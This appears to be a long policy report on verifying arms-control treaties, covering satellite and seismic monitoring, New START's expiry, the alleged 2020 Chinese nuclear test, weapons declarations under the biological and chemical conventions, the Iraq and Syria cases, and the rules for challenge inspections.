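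The detection of the Krasnoyarsk radar met the standard of timely warning, since the radar never came into service. But this was an easy case, because the building was enormous and its location and direction were enough to show a violation. Even so, Soviet officials did not admit the violation until six years after the radar was discovered. Photographs could not show what the radar was for, so the officials had an excuse that was hard to disprove.

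Encrypted telemetry was much less clear-cut. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its engines, fuel and guidance to its engineers. The other side can listen in and work out the missile's size and how much it can carry. Soviet engineers began encrypting some of these signals in the 1970s. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but it did not list the measurements that verification required.

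Soviet officials asked the United States which missile-test signals it needed. The Americans refused to answer, because doing so would have revealed what their listening posts could pick up and how they used the data. The Reagan administration nonetheless declared the encryption a violation. American officials had lost useful evidence about new missiles such as the SS-25, but they could not prove their case to outsiders without exposing their sources. The two countries settled the matter in START, their 1991 missile treaty, which largely banned encryption and required them to exchange recordings of test data.

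### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. They agreed to observe it from March 1976 but did not ratify it until 1990. American officials suspected that several Soviet tests were too large, and in 1984 the Reagan administration called them a "likely violation". Arguments over Soviet cheating held up the treaty in the Senate, as Michael Krepon recalls in a post in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection from the blog Arms Control Wonk.

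Seismographs measure the strength of a tremor, and analysts must convert that into the size of the explosion. The conversion depends on the rock. Nevada, where the United States tested its bombs, lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits it better. Seismologists commonly use these formulas, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

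Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton explosion produces a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Kazakh signal would give about 460 kilotons, three times the true figure. American agencies corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA reportedly changed its method, lowering its estimates by about a fifth.

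Even the right formula leaves random errors in the estimates. If a state tests exactly at the limit, about half the estimates will be too high, so a few above 150 kilotons do not show cheating. A better check is whether the estimates as a whole are consistent with a state that never exceeds 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests passed this check.

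In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. This gave a yield measurement that did not depend on distant seismographs, and both sides could use it to calibrate their instruments. Monitoring from outside the Soviet Union had reliably detected its tests, but measuring their yields in a way both governments accepted required scientists at the site.

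### What the limits left free

Each of these treaties left something unregulated because the other side could not see it well enough.

| What the treaty limited | Main evidence | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water (1963) | Radioactive debris, satellites | Underground tests |
| Long-range missile launchers (1972) | Satellite photographs | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers |
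| Size of underground tests (1974) | Seismographs | Number of tests, improvements to smaller warheads |
| Missiles and bombers by type (1979) | Satellite photographs, observation of flight tests | Accuracy, most spare missiles |

Both countries put their effort into whatever the treaties allowed. By common estimates, the United States went from between 5,000 and 6,000 strategic warheads in 1972 to more than 9,000 in 1979, with hardly any more launchers. The Soviet Union replaved many of its older SS-11 missiles with SS-19s, which could carry roughly three times the weight. The Interim Agreement let it enlarge silos by up to 15 per cent, and Soviet designers made full use of the space.

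The choice of what to count also affected the danger of war. A limit on launchers gives each side an incentive to fit more warheads to each missile. But an attacker who uses two warheads on the silo of a ten-warhead missile may destroy all ten, so each side has more reason to fire first in a crisis. American and Soviet engineers were already developing missiles with multiple warheads before the 1972 agreement, so it did not create this problem, but it did nothing to discourage such missiles.

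Talks on nuclear systems with ranges under 500 kilometres failed for much the same reason as talks on anti-satellite weapons. Perkovich notes that nobody could reliably tell whether a plane at such ranges carried nuclear or conventional weapons.

Limits on visible objects can still be useful. One such limit stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building more silos and gave each a firmer basis for planning. These limits work best when the visible object is expensive and the hidden weapon is useless without it. For example, a warhead poses little immediate threat without a missile to carry it. But a count of launchers is much less informative when the missiles have room for more warheads.

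### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited warheads more directly, allowing each side to deploy up to 1,550 on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects under its nose cone, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains. Woolf notes that even under treaties with inspections, the United States got most of its information from its own sensors.

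Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in late 2022, but Russia refused and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to respect the limits. The treaty therefore depended mainly on observation from outside for its last three years.

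American officials reported in January 2025 that they had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but they were less sure about small excesses. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024, and treats this as a sign of how capable American sensors are. The finding also shows the sensors' weakness, because officials could not say whether a violation had happened. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, disputes that the United States could verify warhead numbers at all without inspections.

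The 2025 assessment does not show that remote monitoring could detect significant violations, although Morić and Korda argue that it does. Officials found no large violation, but we cannot infer from this how likely they would have been to find one had there been one.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not formally reply. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. The Russian foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant found no progress towards a replacement (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

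No agreed system replaced the New START inspections. Each government now relies on its own intelligence, which has less legal protection than before. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means*, written before the treaty's 2021 extension, warned that the formal ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would end with the treaty.

The main risk is a rise in warheads rather than launchers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, though this would take considerable time and money. The United States could load hundreds more onto bombers within days or weeks. If both countries used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

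On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised further dialogue but announced no concrete agreement. China still wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts limits.

### Helping satellites to see

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement without inspectors, in which each state would refrain from interfering with the other's satellites and would also help them. They call this "cooperative technical means".

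To check whether a silo holds a missile, the observing state would choose the silo and a time, and the host would open the lid as a satellite passed. The host could paint the top of the missile a distinctive colour or put a radar reflector in an empty silo. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes. To let the observing state count warheads, the host would remove a missile's nose cone and expose the re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A simpler option would be to assume a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, much as SALT II did.

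Some of this monitoring is already practical. In 2021 private analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within about two months. Commercial satellites typically show details about 30 centimetres across, and a secret American image that Trump published in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimetres. Loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes around 12 hours, so satellites that pass over more frequently have a good chance of seeing the cranes and trucks.

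Satellites have more difficulty verifying what is inside launchers and missiles. Morić and Korda examined a commercial satellite picture of a submarine with its hatches open, and could not tell whether the five bumps in the tubes were missiles or water seals. A satellite also cannot distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. Morić and Korda reply that counting re-entry vehicles would at least set an upper limit, since each holds at most one warhead. This works for the missile on display, but the host knows when the satellite will pass and could remove re-entry vehicles beforehand if it learned too early which missile had been chosen.

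They also suggest ways to watch warhead storage sites, which New START inspectors were not allowed to enter. The host could lay sand or metal chains across the access roads, and radar satellites would detect whether a truck had disturbed them. The host might still move a few warheads undetected, but moving hundreds would be difficult to hide.

Morić and Korda concede that the scheme would at first detect violations less reliably than inspections, yet they also say it could offer the same transparency as New START. The first claim is easier to defend. The scheme should work well for silos and bombers, less well for mobile launchers, and least well for warheads in storage. Its advantage is a much milder trade-off between transparency and security, because the host controls what it shows.

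A government can also publish commercial images without revealing what its spy satellites can do, so it could avoid the difficulty the United States faced over encrypted telemetry. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that states could make commitments on their own, publish a procedure for checking them and invite others to use commercial satellites. This avoids negotiations, but it also lets a state choose a test it is sure to pass.

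### The alleged Chinese test

The day after New START expired, the United States publicly accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China denied the accusation. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

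That treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until nine more states, including the United States and China, ratify it. Its monitoring network already has 307 of its 337 planned facilities in operation. The same day, the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

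On 17 February the CTBTO added that its instruments had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not determine their cause from this data alone. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force.

In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), a Chinese ambassador cited the organisation's first statement as evidence against the charge. But the statement did not clear China, because the organisation's network cannot identify explosions below 500 tonnes. The United States has not published enough evidence to prove the charge either. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, noted in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

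American officials put the magnitude at 2.75. The formula for eastern Kazakhstan converts that to about 5 tonnes, although seismologists derived it from much larger explosions. Liang cites a 2012 report from the US National Academies, which estimated that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A signal equivalent to 5 tonnes could also come from a small earthquake, so it could indicate anything from no explosion at all to one of 100 to 200 tonnes in such a cavity.

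Independent evidence has not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The signal had some features of an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs in satellite pictures of a test on that date, though none would be expected from a well-hidden underground explosion either.

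How much such a small test matters depends on what a weapons designer could learn from it. The National Academies thought tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve more advanced designs. With decoupling, the monitoring network could miss some tests in this higher range.

The United States is trying to improve its sensors. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the country set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September to learn how to detect small nuclear blasts better. Kommersant's *WSJ* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that American officials also held secret talks with China and proposed using radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check for tests. Instruments close to the Chinese test site could detect much smaller explosions,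 but China would have to allow them in. Khrushchev offered a similar arrangement in December 1962, saying he would accept three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil.

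## What a state's own declarations can prove

Satellites can show that a building exists, but often not what people do inside it, so many treaties also require declarations. A cheating state has reason to lie in its declaration, and several have done so. Even a false declaration can help the other parties, because they can check it against what they already know and anything they learn later.

Suppose satellites show 60 buildings in one country that could house a biological weapons factory, and the government declares 52 of them as breweries, vaccine plants and laboratories. Foreign analysts can then check whether each declared brewery buys malt and sells beer, and whether each vaccine plant has licences and customers. They can also concentrate on the eight buildings that the government left out.

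A duty to declare also changes what an accuser has to prove. Because the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons according to their purpose, finding a secret fermentation plant does not prove a violation. Under a treaty that obliged states to declare all such plants, failing to declare one would itself be a violation, whatever the plant made. A cheating state would have to choose between hiding a site, which would be incriminating if anyone found it, and declaring it under a false description, which would tell others where to look.

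An omission makes a declaration wrong, but it does not prove that the government lied. In late 2002 Albania, already a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, discovered about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a forgotten bunker. It reported the find and destroyed the stock.

### Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The text of the Biological Weapons Convention does not require declarations. In 1986, however, its parties agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The parties widened the exchange in 1991 and trimmed it in 2011, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the Convention.

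| Form | What it asks for | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-containment laboratories; since 1991, also biological defence programmes | 1986 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | Efforts to publish biological research and promote its peaceful use | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Relevant laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
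| G | Plants that make human vaccines | 1991 |

The questions on the declaration forms are sensible but leave gaps. An outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk would belong in Form B. Form G does not cover animal vaccines, although Iraq made botulinum toxin in a plant built to produce foot-and-mouth vaccine.

According to a 2006 European Union working paper, only 33 to 45 states a year sent reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and many of the reports were inconsistent or incomplete. The number reached a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had reported that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

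Most governments let only other parties read their reports. In August 2025 the head of the support unit said that 35 per cent of that year's reports were public, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). He had received 102 by then, so fewer than one party in five had published its report. This makes incomplete reports harder to detect, because a scientist who knows of an unlisted laboratory cannot point out the omission without seeing the list.

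Few officials seem to read the reports either. At a workshop in 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the people responsible for their countries' contacts with the Convention. Twenty-nine per cent said they never looked at other states' reports, and only 7 per cent, or about four people, said they did so regularly. The unit itself has no mandate to analyse the reports. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues give this lack of analysis as one reason the exchange has been of limited value.

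A gap in a report is also weak evidence of cheating, since many gaps have ordinary causes. Some officials told the unit that they had no legal power to demand information from other ministries, and others lacked time or staff. Thirty-five parties had never sent a report by August 2025, and hardly anyone suspects most of them of making weapons. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes broad agreement that the reports are not detailed enough to assess compliance. More detailed forms might help, but fewer states might fill them in. According to CBW Events, the parties have discussed changes since 2022, and Russia has pressed for a form on military laboratories abroad.

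The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987. Its early reports listed some of the institutes in its weapons programme but described their work as peaceful or defensive. Nobody could have exposed the programme by reading them. After Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the programme, defected and contradicted that description, the reports became evidence of deception because they had committed the Soviet government to it.

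Russia's 1992 report, which admitted the offensive programme, was also incomplete. It dated the programme from 1946 to March 1992 but gave few details of what the institutes had produced. The US State Department has repeatedly complained that Russia's reports since then do not satisfactorily show whether it destroyed the programme's weapons or converted them to peaceful use.

The United States has also left work out of its annual reports. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American projects that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of growing bacteria. The US government had not declared the projects, but said they were defensive and therefore legal. Treating every omission as a sign of an offensive programme would mean accusing the United States too.

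### Chemical and nuclear declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each new party to declare, within 30 days, any chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check what it has declared. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed.

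Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, importing and exporting states each report their trade in some chemicals. If one state declares that it sold 100 tonnes to another, and the other declares that it bought 60, the OPCW can ask both about the difference. Such mismatches are common and usually result from different customs rules, so they rarely prove much on their own.

Nuclear inspectors use a bookkeeping check called a material balance:

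unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on the accuracy of the measurements. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could show a discrepancy of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, even if nobody had stolen any. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and seals.

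A material balance covers only the material that a state declares, but other evidence can reveal undeclared material. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its laboratory and had the dust analysed. Part of any batch of plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the ratio of the two indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to operations in at least three years. They showed that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms.

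The model protocol that the IAEA drew up after its failure in Iraq extends declarations to nuclear research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. A state that wants to hide an enrichment plant must also hide the workshops that supply it. The IAEA can compare these declarations with satellite images, environmental samples and other states' export reports.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

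After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its biological weapons and sent inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check. Iraq admitted only to a small research programme and said it had never produced weapons. The inspectors disproved this with a material balance for growth medium, the mixture of nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria.

Hospitals use growth medium to identify infections, so Iraq had a legitimate reason to buy some. But around the beginning of 1995, after a tip from Israeli intelligence, UNSCOM obtained sales records from European suppliers showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, mostly in 1988. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing.

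Iraqi hospitals used at most about 200 kilograms a year. From 1988 to 1994 they could therefore have used up to 1.4 tonnes, which leaves

39 − 22 − (7 × 0.2) = 15.6 tonnes

None of these figures was exact, but the gap was too large for small errors to explain. The hospitals would have had to use about 2.4 tonnes a year, twelve times the estimate, to finish 17 tonnes in seven years.

Iraq replied that the health ministry had ordered too much growth medium by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed the missing medium at provincial hospitals in 1991. The packaging made this explanation hard to believe. Growth medium spoils once its container is opened, so hospitals buy it in jars of up to about a kilogram, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

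UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used some of its bacterial growth medium to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

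The balance forced Iraq to admit production before any senior defector had spoken, but it could not reveal the bombs and warheads. It also depended on records that Iraq did not control. Iraq's declaration looked plausible until inspectors compared it with suppliers' sales records, and if Iraq had made its own growth medium, there would have been no such records to check.

The same kind of calculation later misled governments. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological agents in 1991, but it had done so without witnesses and could not document the amounts, so UN inspectors still could not account for all the material. In January 2003 President George W. Bush cited UN estimates that Iraq had possessed enough material to make more than 25,000 litres of anthrax and had not accounted for it. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 or 1992. A discrepancy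 shows that a declaration does not account for some material, but not that the material still exists.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus (AP, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients and about 1,200 unfilled munitions. Ships took the chemicals out of the country by June 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

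Syria's chemical weapons declaration was correct about a large stockpile but far from complete. A team that the OPCW set up in 2014 found traces of nerve agents at sites where Syria had declared no work on them. Syria also said it had used up or converted about 2,000 chemical munitions but could not document this. By 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times.

The OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria. It held three rounds of consultations in 2024, but 19 issues were still open at the end of the year, according to UNODA. In July 2020 the OPCW's council had given Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the other parties suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

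The part of its stockpile that Syria declared helped to expose what it had kept. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW compared the sarin with an ingredient that Syria had surrendered for destruction in 2014. The two shared unusual impurities, and the investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. Without the declaration, they would have had no such sample.

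Inspectors could look for the missing weapons much more freely after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) says that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete". Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Since March 2025, its teams had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and found chemical agent in buried barrels. They judged that at least four of the sites might have to be declared.

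In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in northern and central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces dropped on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those they fired at Ghouta in 2013, the news site Arab 48 reported. The new government has an interest in exposing the old one, but inspectors saw the weapons for themselves. Russia still questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*, while France said the find was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme.

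The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first declared chemical weapons that Syria had verifiably destroyed since 2014. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. The Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

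Even a cooperative government cannot account for everything. The OPCW says that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The discovery in May also does not mean that all of the 100 or more suspected locations hold weapons, and inspectors had not yet visited most of them.

### What a comparison needs

A reader who has only a state's declaration can catch only careless lies, such as totals that do not add up or a laboratory that disappears from one year's report without explanation. The Soviet reports avoided such mistakes, and a government that prepares its figures carefully can usually do the same.

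Outside data that a state cannot alter make its declaration much more informative. Iraq could rewrite its hospital figures but not the invoices in its suppliers' files, and North Korea could not change how quickly plutonium decays. Zakaria and Naik propose comparing the biological reports with what governments already tell the World Health Organization about disease outbreaks and the Security Council about weapons controls. Because the same governments write all of these reports, the comparison would expose inconsistencies more readily than a well-coordinated lie. Foreign sellers' records are harder to manipulate, so they would also be useful for checking declarations of AI chips.

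Confronting a state with a discrepancy reveals what the other side knows. Iraq submitted several supposedly final accounts of its biological programme, and often admitted only what inspectors could already prove. Inspectors can reduce this problem by asking broad questions before they show their evidence. A state that does not know which invoices they hold may then disclose more than it needs to, or tell a lie that they can disprove.

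Comparisons are more useful for showing that a declaration is false than for finding what it leaves out. The OPCW had good evidence from 2014 that Syria's account was incomplete, but it did not find the bombs and rockets until 2026. By then it had the help of a government that wanted them found, and access to places that Assad's officials had never declared.

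## Inspections on demand

In the ten years before Bashar al-Assad fell, no other party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have demanded an inspection of an undeclared Syrian site. Any of them could have done so at any time, with as little as 12 hours' notice, and Syria would have had no right to refuse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector with the OPCW, calls the right to request one the most significant part of the convention. Routine inspectors visit only the sites a state has declared, so a state can keep them away from an illicit plant by not declaring it.

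| Type of visit | Who starts it | Where | Can the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | The inspectorate | Declared sites | No |
| Challenge inspection | Another party to the treaty | Any site, declared or not | No, under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Special inspection | The IAEA, when a state's information seems inadequate | Places outside its routine access | The agency seeks the state's agreement, but its board can insist |
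| Invited visit | The host, or others with its consent | Wherever the host allows | Yes |

The Soviet Union invited the visitors who saw the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 and the Biopreparat institutes in 1991. An invited visit works well if the host wants inspectors to find something. In August 2025, weapons experts from Assad's former programme told the OPCW about an undeclared location. OPCW (2026) reports that, because the area was unsafe, it postponed the visit and advised the new Syrian government to guard the items where they were. Inspectors went after Syria sent the necessary security information on 4 January 2026. Under Assad, a five-month delay would have given officials ample time to empty the site.

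### From the 1984 draft to the 1987 retreat

West Germany agreed to international inspections for chemical weapons in 1954, as a condition of joining its Western allies. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) calls this a unique obligation at the time. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed such inspections, and Western governments said they could not agree to a chemical ban without inspections. UNIDIR is somewhat sceptical of that explanation, because military commanders were also reluctant to give up weapons they thought useful.

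On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Under its "open invitation", every state would agree in advance to open its military and government-owned sites to inspectors at short notice. A Soviet text from that year, on the Marxists Internet Archive, claims that Washington wrote the draft to rule out any progress. The suspicion had some basis, since the United States had sometimes proposed inspections expecting Moscow to refuse. The draft was also lopsided, because the Soviet state owned all its chemical factories, while most American ones were private and fell outside the open invitation. The United States amended this provision in 1986.

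The Soviet Union first accepted inspections on demand for army exercises. In September 1986, 35 states agreed in Stockholm to announce large exercises 42 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion or use it as cover for one. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* describes 33 months of talks that achieved little until the last three weeks. By then the Politburo had overruled the objections of the chief of the general staff.

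The agreement (reproduced by the research centre CVCE, 2012) let any state that doubted another's compliance ask to inspect the area concerned. The host had to agree within 24 hours of the request and admit the team within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute could not delay the inspection. Inspectors could work from the ground or the air and had to finish within 48 hours of reaching the area.

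Several limits made inspections on demand tolerable. No state had to accept more than three a year, or more than one from the same country. A team had at most four members, and the host could keep them out of sensitive installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft. However, an ally could use up one of the three inspections with a friendly visit. States did use the system, and Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, writes that reports from 18 inspections suggest a general willingness to follow the rules, despite occasional rumours that some teams or hosts had ignored their spirit.

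In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" to verify the planned treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz a more extensive inspection system than Washington was prepared to accept.

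On 25 August American negotiators presented a reduced plan that allowed far fewer surprise visits to suspect sites and no longer stationed inspectors at missile factories. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports two explanations. State Department officials said that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles, and that a total ban would be easier to check than the earlier plan to allow each side 100 warheads. Other officials said the change would stop Moscow from using inspections to spy on unrelated sites. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, expressed the same fear, and European countries that hosted the missiles had raised questions about inspections on their territory.

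The official explanation is partly convincing, since one missile is enough to prove a violation of a total ban. But it does not explain why the final treaty brought back inspectors at the factory gates even though the ban was total. The treaty also allowed short-notice visits only to listed sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* describes a stricter plan that would have opened any suspect facility at two hours' notice, and reports that some Senate Democrats were considering opposing the treaty partly because of intrusive inspections. The State Department denied that it had softened its position, but a Soviet spokesman quoted in Time welcomed the change.

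The chemical negotiations followed a similar course. In August 1987 Shevardnadze accepted compulsory challenge inspections. American officials then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at secret American bases, and by 1991 they favoured a version that gave the host more time and more ways to protect itself. Much of that version went into the final treaty.

### A chemical challenge, hour by hour

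*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the rights of each side, and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the timetable. A state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, the 41 parties that oversee the organisation. The request names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host must be told.

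The table shows the slowest schedule that the rules allow for an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council may stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| Arrival | The inspectors present their mandate |
| 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
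| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The host must let them inside |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can have up to five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. No inspector need be at the site for the first two days. The host itself must log traffic from the twelfth hour, but Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the OPCW considered such logs "utterly lacking in credibility". His report summarises a workshop in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical complex.

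Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can film the exits, search departing lorries and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide. They cannot search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the team could check only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums. A violator could remove documents or a few small items in private cars, but would find it harder to remove a production line or clean contaminated drains.

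The two sides may spend up to 72 hours negotiating the boundary. The host can propose a larger one as long as it encloses the whole requested area. A larger boundary keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it also gives a violator more places to hide things. If the two sides cannot agree, the host's boundary stands, but the host must still give access inside the requested area by the 108th hour. Inspectors get into declared sites sooner. At a declared chemical factory, they reach the boundary within 24 hours and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

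Once inside, the team has 84 hours, day and night. It can interview staff, check purchase records against what the plant claims to make and, if the host agrees, take samples. Tucker's experts thought inspectors were unlikely to find chemical shells but might find a pattern of discrepancies. Practical problems could waste much of the time. In a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what people told them.

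The requesting state may send an observer if the host agrees. In a British exercise, the person playing the observer had secret orders to collect intelligence. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding information.

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. They report what they found and how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask.

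### What the host may cover

An imaginary air base can illustrate managed access. A rival suspects that the base stores shells filled with nerve agent. The base has an experimental aircraft, a building where staff decode intercepted messages, and 40 ammunition bunkers.

| Part of the base | What the host may do | How it can still answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hangar | Cover the aircraft | Lift part of the cover and show that there are no shells underneath |
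| Decoding building | Remove papers, log off computers and admit one inspector | Show that the rooms contain no chemical stores or laboratory |
| Ammunition bunkers | Ask inspectors to choose a number of them at random | Open those bunkers and let inspectors check whether shells contain liquid |
| Waste water | Limit the analysis to chemicals listed in the treaty and what they break down into | Let the inspectors test for those chemicals |

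Inspectors who choose 10 of 40 bunkers at random have a 25 per cent chance of reaching chemical shells if one bunker holds them, and a 70 per cent chance if four do. They can improve their chances by looking for signs such as protective suits and decontamination equipment near a bunker.

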